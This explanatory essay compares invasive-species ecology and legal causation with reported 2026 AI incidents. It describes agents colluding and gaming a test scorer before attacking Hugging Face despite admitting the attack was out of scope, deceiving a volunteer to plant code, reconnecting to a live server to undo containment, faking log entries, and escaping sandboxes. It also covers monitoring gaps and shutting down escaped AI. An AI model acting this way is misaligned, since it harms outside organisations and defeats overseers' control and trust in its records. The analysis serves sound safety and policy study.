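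An explanation can stop at a proximate cause, which acts directly on the natives, or go back to an ultimate cause, which brought the proximate one about. If smallmouth bass eat the humpback chub of the Grand Canyon, the bass are the proximate cause. The falling level of Lake Powell, which warmed the river and let bass through the dam, is a more ultimate cause, and the overuse of the Colorado that lowered the lake is more ultimate still. "Ultimate" does not mean "more important". The chain has no natural end, and tracing every decline back to human population growth does little to help a manager decide what to do.

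People tend to blame only the most recent cause. Rothman and Greenland compare this to treating the switch as the only cause of a light coming on, when the light also needs wiring, a bulb and power. They also describe a person whose old head injury leads to a fall on an icy path years later. The injury and the ice interacted to break the person's hip, despite the gap in time. Similarly, when an invader finishes off a population depleted by dams, the dams and the invader interacted to cause the loss.

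The avoidable shares are the right figures for preventing a loss, even though they add up to more than 100%. A manager should compare the gain from each measure with its cost, and allow for the order in which the measures are taken, since removing the invader regains 30 plants if done first but only 10 if done after repair. The cause that best explains a loss may be one that nobody can change, such as a drought, while a lesser cause may be cheap to remove.

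Strictly, though, an attributable fraction compares the real world with one in which the cause had never existed. Ferguson and colleagues stress that it does not describe the effect of eliminating the cause today. Removing an invader now differs from its never having arrived wherever it has already changed the soil or exhausted the native seed.

Only people can be answerable for a decline, and how far they are depends partly on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern define a person's blame as the responsibility they could have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet, and each shooter thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one. The person who fires the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, settlers who put out meadow fires may have been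 responsible for the loss of wildflowers without being much to blame for it. Courts often ask instead what a person should have known, which would count against anyone who releases a well-known invasive species today.

Not all philosophers and lawyers accept these divisions. In *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, Dray finds the line between explaining and attributing "remarkably elusive". In *Choosing what we mean by "causation" in the law*, Stapleton would reserve the word for inquiries that compare the actual world with a hypothetical one. Her proposal would avoid some confusion, but people would still need to ask the other questions under other names. In practice, the line is easiest to see when the answers differ, for example when the person at fault is dead and the cheapest remedy falls to somebody else.

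### Fragile victims and later acts

Two legal rules deal with harm that depended on an existing weakness. The first is that a wrongdoer must take the victim as found. In *Smith v Leech Brain*, a 1962 English case, a splash of molten metal burnt a worker's lip because his employers had been negligent. The burn turned cancerous and he died. According to Estates Gazette, nine years of exposure to tar and vapours at a gasworks had already made him prone to cancer. The judge held the employers liable for the death as well as the burn.

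In the plant example, the rule would make a person who wrongfully released the invader on disturbed ground liable for the 30 plants lost to it there. That person could not argue in defense that the loss would have been only 10 plants on intact ground. They would not be liable for the 40 plants that disturbance had already destroyed.

The rule does not make a defendant pay for harm that an unstable condition would have caused anyway, according to *Thin skull & crumbling skull* (2024), a guide to Canadian cases by Courthouse Libraries BC. If erosion was already going to reduce the 60 plants to 45, the person who released the invader would owe for only 15.

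Holding someone liable for a death can seem harsh when most people would have suffered only a burn. The usual reply is that somebody has to bear the loss, and it should be the negligent employer rather than the injured worker. The rule does not excuse whoever made the victim fragile. It settled what the employers owed, and a claim against the gasworks would have needed its own evidence of fault. Likewise, people who degrade a river can remain responsible for weakening it, even if someone else later releases a predator into it.

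The second rule can protect them, because a later voluntary act may break the chain of responsibility between an earlier wrong and the final harm. In *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a negligent driver caused an accident in a tunnel, and a police officer then gave an order that led to a second accident. The driver was not liable for the second accident. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Interactive key cases* explains that the officer's order departed so unreasonably from correct practice that the court treated it as the sole cause.

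The rule is easier to accept when one of the causes is a deliberate act. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which one person drops a lit cigarette near a forest and another pours oil on the dying flames. For Hart and Honoré, only the second person caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern reply that the answer depends on what the second person would have done without the cigarette. If that person would not have started a fire, the cigarette was also a cause.

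Someone who creates a weakness may therefore escape liability for the harm that follows when another person chooses to exploit it, though not for damage already done. This could reduce the incentive to repair dangerous conditions. Courts can limit the problem by making an exception when the first person had a duty to guard against that act. A fish that swims through a turbine makes no voluntary choice in the legal sense, so its arrival would not break the chain of causation for a dam operator, but an angler illegally stocking the same fish might. It is harder to say whether an AI system's action could break the chain.

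Some legal theorists regard such rulings as policy decisions presented as findings about causation. Wright (2001), in *Causation in the law*, describes critics who would drop causation and appeal directly to the social goals that they think do or should decide who pays. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, replies with psychology experiments that support Hart and Honoré's claim that people pick out abnormal events and voluntary choices as causes. This suggests that judges are not simply inventing the distinctions, though a shared intuition can still lead to bad incentives.

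Shares of legal liability do not always have to add up to 100%. If two people's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it, Chockler and Halpern give each person a responsibility of 1/2. American courts can hold each thrower liable for the full $100, so that the owner gets paid even if one of them has no money. The owner still collects only $100 in total, and how the throwers split that amount is a separate question.

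## Whether rogue AI would cause harm alone or through existing weaknesses

Researchers who study AI risks disagree about causes much as ecologists do. A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and operators did not authorise and resists or escapes correction. If one did great harm, the main cause might be the system itself or weaknesses that people had already left in place, such as insecure software or poor oversight. In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human help, broke into several organisations' computers, so there is now some evidence to examine.

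### Three accounts of the danger

The oldest account blames the AI itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises work by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others in which AI systems rapidly seize control. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls this the decisive view, because a single overwhelming event settles humanity's future. On this view, a capable enough AI could seize control even if no one had been careless.

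The claim that a superior AI would need no existing weakness to cause harm resembles the driver model but goes further. Chestnut blight killed healthy trees in eastern forests, and on this view a superior AI would likewise overwhelm institutions that were working normally. But the chestnuts were still susceptible to the fungus. An invasive species can drive a decline without earlier damage only if the native species is vulnerable to it. A more defensible claim is that human systems would be vulnerable enough in their ordinary state.

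Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms, usually treated as matters of ethics or social policy, build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that the deep integration of AI into society itself creates weaknesses, which a later shock can turn into a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose influence over society's main systems without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile AI.

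These gradual accounts resemble the back-seat driver model. Competition between firms creates openings for AI systems, and dependence on them then makes it harder to go back, much as cheatgrass changes fires in its own favour. The harm comes mostly through the numerical pathway, from how many systems there are and how widely they spread. The comparison fails because people, unlike native wildflowers, choose to let the newcomer in. They adopt AI because it is useful to them, and they may welcome every step. *Why do we need social singularity?* also notes that the gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. Invasions can be interrupted too, as the ageing patches of garlic mustard show.

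*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) warns that working only on hazards could leave humanity more susceptible to catastrophe by indirect routes. The paper defines a hazard as an external source of peril and a vulnerability as a weakness within human systems. It also considers exposure, which in disaster research usually means the people and property within a hazard's reach. On a strict reading, a catastrophe needs all three. For AI, the hazard might be a rogue system, the vulnerability might be insecure software, and the exposure might be every hospital that runs on that software.

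This is the interacting-drivers model with a third factor. It is probably the most useful account for describing a particular incident, but it is hard to prove wrong. Every successful attack reveals a vulnerability, so the claim that attacks need one can be tested only if somebody identifies the weakness beforehand. The fire ant dispute had the same problem when Tschinkel and King suggested counting natural floods as disturbance.

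None of these accounts is a passenger model, in which removing the AI would change little because human criminals would have used the same weakness anyway.

### How an AI differs from an invader

An AI agent can try many routes past a barrier, keep the ones that work and pass them to other agents. A smallmouth bass does not search a dam for a way through. A plant tests many sites by scattering seed, but one seed's success does not guide where later seeds land. A single small gap may therefore matter much more when an AI is looking for it.

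AI agents can also create new weaknesses. Invasive species such as common reed can too, but only as a by-product of how they grow, whereas an agent can design a weakness in a particular defence. A weakness that investigators find after an attack may therefore not have existed before it, and counting it as prior fragility would exaggerate the human share of the blame.

Another difference is that nobody designed the zebra mussel's threads, whereas developers train AI models. Much of what a model contributes to an incident therefore comes from earlier human decisions about training. The practical question is often who could more easily have prevented the harm, the people who built the model or the people who built its surroundings.

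AI is easier to test than an invasive species in one respect, because researchers can run the same model in the same setting a hundred times. But a model may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test, a problem researchers don't have with a grass in an experimental plot.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

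OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a service they all used. They spent much of their effort trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

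The human errors were considerable. The test designers estimated that roughly 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken through the specified flaw. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. The shared service let agents contact each other. OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Somebody had also left working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet.

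OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack. *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, a Republic World article carrying Reuters reporting, dates the attack to 11–13 July and says OpenAI recognised its own agents' part in it only after Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI said the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. Late detection cannot have started the attack, but it removed a chance to stop it.

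The models also contributed a good deal. Their instructions clearly allowed only the specified flaw. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in, and they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Agents had also been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so the habit predated the July test. One OpenAI researcher suggested that earlier training to collaborate might explain some of the behaviour.

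About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This split depends partly on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched, so it does not show that the research model was more likely to attack.

The attack fits the interacting-drivers model best. Impossible tasks seem to have led the agents to look for cheats, but the agents then got past barriers that OpenAI had meant to stop them. Estimating how much each factor contributed would require running the same number of the same agents on tasks they could all solve. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked. METR itself had said that a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges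 independent root cause investigations*.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, although it was one of the models under investigation. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI blamed an unusual combination of test conditions, a very persistent model and interaction between agents in its own report. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging at least 80 incidents and inadequate isolation of its experimental systems. OpenAI denies systematic neglect and says that every large developer faces such risks. The suit emphasizes human error, but it probably would have done so whatever the model had contributed, because a lawsuit has to be about what people should have done differently.

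### Anthropic's three breaches

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own security tests. A misconfiguration had left a test environment run by another company connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

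TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, an article by an employee of a security company, distinguishes incidents in which models broke through isolation from those in which a configuration error left a route to the internet open and the models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's breaches seem to be of the second kind, whereas the OpenAI agents had to break through a barrier.

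Arranged like a factorial experiment, the Anthropic case gives the following numbers of breached organisations. Only the 3 was observed, and the zeros are what one would expect from the other combinations.

| | Test sealed off | Test open to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| No model attacking | 0 | 0 |
| Model attacking | 0 | 3 |

The harm required both an open internet connection and a model that would use it to break into a real company. All of it therefore came from the interaction of the two causes, and removing either would have prevented it. Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that Anthropic attributed the incidents to failures of the testing environment. That explanation is correct but incomplete, and it is more comfortable for a company that sells the models than one that faults the models themselves.

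The error explains how the attacks reached outsiders, but not why a model would continue if it came across signs that its targets were real. How much blame the model deserves depends on how clear any such signs were.

The passenger model does not fit this case either, unless someone else would soon have broken into the same three organisations. The organisations were presumably exposed to human attackers before the tests began, but those attackers might all have failed.

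### Different models in the same setting

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. In the worst, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept the code, but the volunteer refused.

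| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, chance would have produced a gap this large only about 2% of the time. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

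AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access, so the main safeguards were alike across models, but the tasks varied. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible without going out of scope. AISI does not say how many of these runs each model had. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but AISI says they did not specifically forbid deceiving people or using the internet for other purposes. Some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions cannot fully explain this behavior.

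In September AISI published a more deliberate, simulated comparison. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's report gives no run counts. If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the numbers of runs were unequal, the evidence could be weaker.

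The safeguards may also have differed between models. Help Net Security says that AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers but does not mention the other models' classifiers. If Sol's were still on, they could explain part of the gap.

Completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to go out of scope, so Sol might have attempted more attacks than it completed. But Astra also carried out unsanctioned activities of all kinds at a higher rate than Sol, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Other models also behave this way. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least sometimes, including Sol, which did so in 12.6% of tests.

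Assuming the conditions were alike, replacing Sol with Astra in that setting raised the rate of completed attacks by about 23 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model matters. It cannot show how much of Astra's 29.2% was due to the setting, because every run took place in a permissive one. Two invented sets of results for a well-secured setting show why:

| | Permissive setting (measured) | Secured setting, if security makes no difference | Secured setting, if the attacks need a weakness |
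|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 29.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 6.3% | 0% |

AISI's measurements are compatible with either set. The setting would account for none of the attacks in one set and all of them in the other, so the measurements can't show how much it contributed. Trials that removed an invader only from disturbed ground had the same limitation.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person could have refused, so some of the attacks may have happened because of the automatic reply. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model also began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have led it to try less conventional methods. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote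 the instructions to put only listed, local parts of the environment in scope, so vague instructions were not necessary for the attacks.

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that detects that it is in a simulation might attack more readily because no real person can be harmed, or less readily because someone is probably watching.

The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and a flag is not the same as a completed attack. But both results could be right, because which model is more dangerous may depend on the task. Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary programming and worse in a hacking exercise, just as a grass can be harmless in one habitat and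 dominant in another.

### A better-defended network

The nearest thing to a test against a well-secured network came in December, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built. It had stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulated networks and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, so a long search for weaknesses is now cheap.

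AISI had told the models to carry out these attacks, so the results show what the models can do but don't measure how often they would exceed their instructions. The safeguards were off and no security team was watching. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, so even the hardened network contained an accidental weakness.

Despite these flaws, the test gives the decisive view limited support. The same defences stopped Sol but not the Astra models, so how fragile a network is depends on the attacker. As models improve, even well-maintained networks can become vulnerable without changing, and the distinction between a harmful AI and a weak target becomes less meaningful. However, breaking into one small simulated network is very far from seizing control of a society.

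Measuring how much the hardening achieved would require testing the same models on a weakly defended network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* mentions an April test on such a network, but with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The article also quotes the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the December result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

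### Autumn cases and false alarms

An experiment in October shows how AI agents can behave when people change the setting partway through. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post based on reporting by BleepingComputer, the company Trajectory Labs gave agents the impossible task of obtaining official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the problem set.

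When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents identified the substitution and reconnected to the real server. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The order never to stop may well have caused much of this behaviour, and the experiment had no comparison group without it. But if the account is accurate, the agents undid the change meant to contain them. Fire ants also returned to cleared plots, but only by foraging and nesting as usual.

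People can also blame AI for harm it had no part in, as they can with cats in Australia. In November, failures disrupted Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the bank JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence could be responsible, but said he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. The explanations that emerged were a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

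Engineers can usually trace such failures because computers keep detailed records, which ecologists lack for most extinct species. But those records are only useful if they are genuine. Wijk and his colleagues found that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the fakes they noticed were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

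## Hardening society or stopping the AI

Either sealing off the test or changing the model would have prevented Anthropic's three breaches. People worried about rogue AI in general have the same two options. They can repair the weaknesses an AI might use, as managers restore a habitat, or act on the AI itself, as managers remove an invader.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call these two strategies adaptation and capability modification. Capability modification changes which AI systems exist or who can use them. Adaptation reduces the harm done by whatever systems exist, by making dangerous uses harder, blocking the first harm or limiting the damage that follows. For attacks on a power grid, adaptation could mean detecting intruders sooner, using AI to fix flaws in the grid's software, and practising how to restart the grid. They compare capability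 modification to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to adjusting to a warmer climate. They think work on advanced AI has focused too heavily on changing the AI.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. He calls this defensive acceleration and suggests defences against ways an AI might take over. Better computer security would protect against hacking, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines would protect against an engineered plague, and fact-checking tools would protect against mass persuasion. He wants many people to control these defences because a central authority could itself become the danger.

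### Repairing software with AI

The best-measured attempts at hardening are in software. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations search their own code for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, gives approved defenders two tiers of access, one to general models and one to models trained for security work. Both companies want defenders to find the flaws before attackers have equally capable models.

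Finding software flaws has become easy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

Fixing flaws has been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it will probably rise as maintainers finish the slower repairs.

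Outside counts are no more encouraging. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put the total reported by 22 May at 1,596, with 97 confirmed as patched. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger when the project was nearly five months old:

| What was counted | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported, 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
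| All open-source flaws reported, 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Ledger entries, after almost five months | 2,736 | 202 | 7% |
| All findings, after almost five months | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |

As with extinctions, the percentage depends on the denominator. The 26,153 findings include many that nobody had checked, so 0.8% makes the repair effort look worse than it was. The numerator is also uncertain, since Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger listed 202. Many of the flaws may also be less serious than Claude's ratings suggested. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but others share his doubts. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier noted that almost none of the flaws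 had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

Companies repair their own code faster than volunteers repair open-source code. Anthropic says its customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and attributes the difference largely to the slower disclosure process that volunteers must follow. OpenAI says human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed since March, across more than 30,000 codebases, but this figure is self-reported and combines trivial flaws with dangerous ones. Both companies see fixing flaws as the bottleneck. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak on 22 June, it argued that fixing flaws had become harder than finding them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*.

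A repair also protects nobody until users install it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but did not release a new version at the time. Users remained exposed until OpenAI found the flaw months later.

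Like most of the Australian weed studies, these figures measure the work done rather than its benefit, so none of them shows that successful attacks have become rarer. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well a society could cope with advanced AI, which might eventually make it possible to measure that benefit.

The cost is also hard to state. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and similar bodies. That figure covers access to the models but not the staff who check and install the repairs.

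Institutions take longer to harden than software. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, protecting whistleblowers and removing harmful AI systems from positions of authority. They also note that society took decades to act on smoking after people understood its dangers.

### What a more capable AI does to the value of repair

Repair works best against an AI that depends on weaknesses people already know about. Suppose a network has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and defenders repair each flaw with the same probability. The attacker fails only if the defenders have repaired every flaw it can find:

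chance of a break-in = 1 − (share repaired)^(number of flaws the AI can find)

| Share of flaws repaired | AI that can find 2 of the 20 | AI that can find all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 19% | 88% |
| 99% | 2% | 18% |

Repairing 90% of the flaws stops most attacks by the weaker AI but hardly any by the stronger one. Against the stronger AI, nearly all the benefit comes from the last 10% of repairs. These figures are invented, but they are consistent with the December test, in which AISI's hardened network stopped Sol but neither Astra model.

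The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because a single flaw doesn't open everything in a well-designed network. If the AIs had to get through three separate layers, each 90% repaired, the stronger AI's chance of success would fall from 88% to about 68%, and the weaker AI's would fall below 1%. Layers therefore help against both, but more against the weaker one.

Programmers also keep adding new flaws, and an AI may find flaws faster than people can repair them. But defenders can run the same model on their code and fix the flaws it finds before release, so users don't need a patch for them. Anthropic hopes this will give defenders a "permanent advantage". That could happen for software still under development. Hospitals and water companies running old software will not benefit until someone replaces it, and in the meantime another capable model could find any flaw that defenders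 have found but not fixed.

### Training, withholding and pausing

Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, usually by rewarding good behaviour. If it worked reliably, it would be the cheapest measure, because every copy of the model would inherit the result. The evidence so far is mixed. Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's coding tasks but worse in AISI's hacking exercise, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Bernardi and colleagues add that anyone who obtains a copy of a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and that some developers will never add them.

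On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release models as capable as Mythos Preview to the public. In early August OpenAI delayed its forthcoming model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model on 10 August. OpenAI was therefore following both strategies, holding back its newest model while using an older one to prepare for it.

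Withholding a model's release gives defenders more time, but it does little to protect against a model that goes wrong inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

Pausing training deals with that gap more directly. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Training had evidently restarted by September, when another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training again and resumed on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

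OpenAI spent the September pause hardening its own laboratory. It barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company says it then fixed. It also says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

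Pauses work quickly because a company can stop its own training within hours, but they have no lasting effect by themselves. Similarly, cold water releases from Glen Canyon Dam kept bass from breeding only while the releases continued. The first pause did not prevent the September incident. Whether the second pause achieved more depends on the repairs, and most of the evidence about those comes from OpenAI itself.

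An 11-day pause would also give everyone else very little time. Open-source maintainers had fixed 97 flaws by late May and 421 some hundred days later, or about three a day if the counts are comparable. At that rate, they would fix about 35 flaws during the pause, while 2,096 reported flaws were still awaiting confirmed repairs.

### Shutting down an escaped system

If an AI escapes, someone has to find it and switch it off. This is fairly easy while it is still running on machines its developer controls, and OpenAI says it contained the September incident. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes a much harder case, in which an AI copies itself across the internet and the copies work together.

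Vermeer (2025) considers three emergency measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread worldwide and threatened human survival. His study for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, finds none of them reliable.

Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could send out pulses that damage electronics. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings might shield the most important computers, while the power grid that people depend on could fail. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

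Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI's copies to spread and coordinate. But the network has few central points of failure, most of its main operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would leave the existing copies running, and people would have to hunt them down without the internet.

The remaining measure is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer likens the first kind to introducing an invasive pest, and the rosy wolfsnail, which was released to control pests, is a discouraging precedent. Programs that hunt the rogue AI could also escape human control, because they would need independence to win. Their main advantage is that governments could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to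 find computing power wherever it could. Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work than the other two measures, but they remain speculative.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he expects to be better wherever people can identify the target. Identifying it takes preparation. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack. Vermeer concludes that governments should agree on plans before a crisis and that preventing one matters most.

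### One system or the next ten

Stopping one AI achieves little if the same openings admit the next. Suppose each advanced system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster through existing weaknesses, independently of the others:

| | One system | Ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 5% | 40% |
| Stop one system | 0% | 37% |
| Harden society enough to halve each system's chance | 2.5% | 22% |

Stopping the AI is clearly better than hardening society when only one system is dangerous, but if there are ten, stopping one barely reduces the total danger, while hardening society reduces the danger from all of them. A training method that every developer adopted, or a limit that bound them all, would also affect all ten, so this is a stronger argument against stopping systems one at a time than against acting on AI in general.

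The number of capable systems is likely to grow. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Controls on a few companies therefore cover a shrinking share of the systems at any given level of ability, though the most advanced models may still come from a handful of developers.

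### Careless developers and determined rivals

A developer that expects everyone else to patch their systems has less reason to control its own models. Project Glasswing is an example of this worry, because the company that built a dangerous model also gets credit for helping people defend against it.

The reply is that a hospital's old software does not excuse the company whose agent breaks into it, any more than the worker's history excused his employers in *Smith v Leech Brain*. Buterin suggests making developers and the companies that offer their models liable for harm, as well as users. He also suggests making the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over liable, which would encourage repairs but could shift costs from a careless developer to its victims unless the developer still had to pay. The reply also depends on laws that may not be passed. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches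 to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that 24 US experts, surveyed in early 2025, had limited optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions.

There may also be too little time to harden the world's defences if AI surpasses people within a few years. Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism of his original proposal. He replies that liability could start the work now. If he were convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would favour a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week, and the bodies could not exempt one country's chips while stopping another's. The pause would give more time for hardening, since he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will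 probably run on a laptop in five years.

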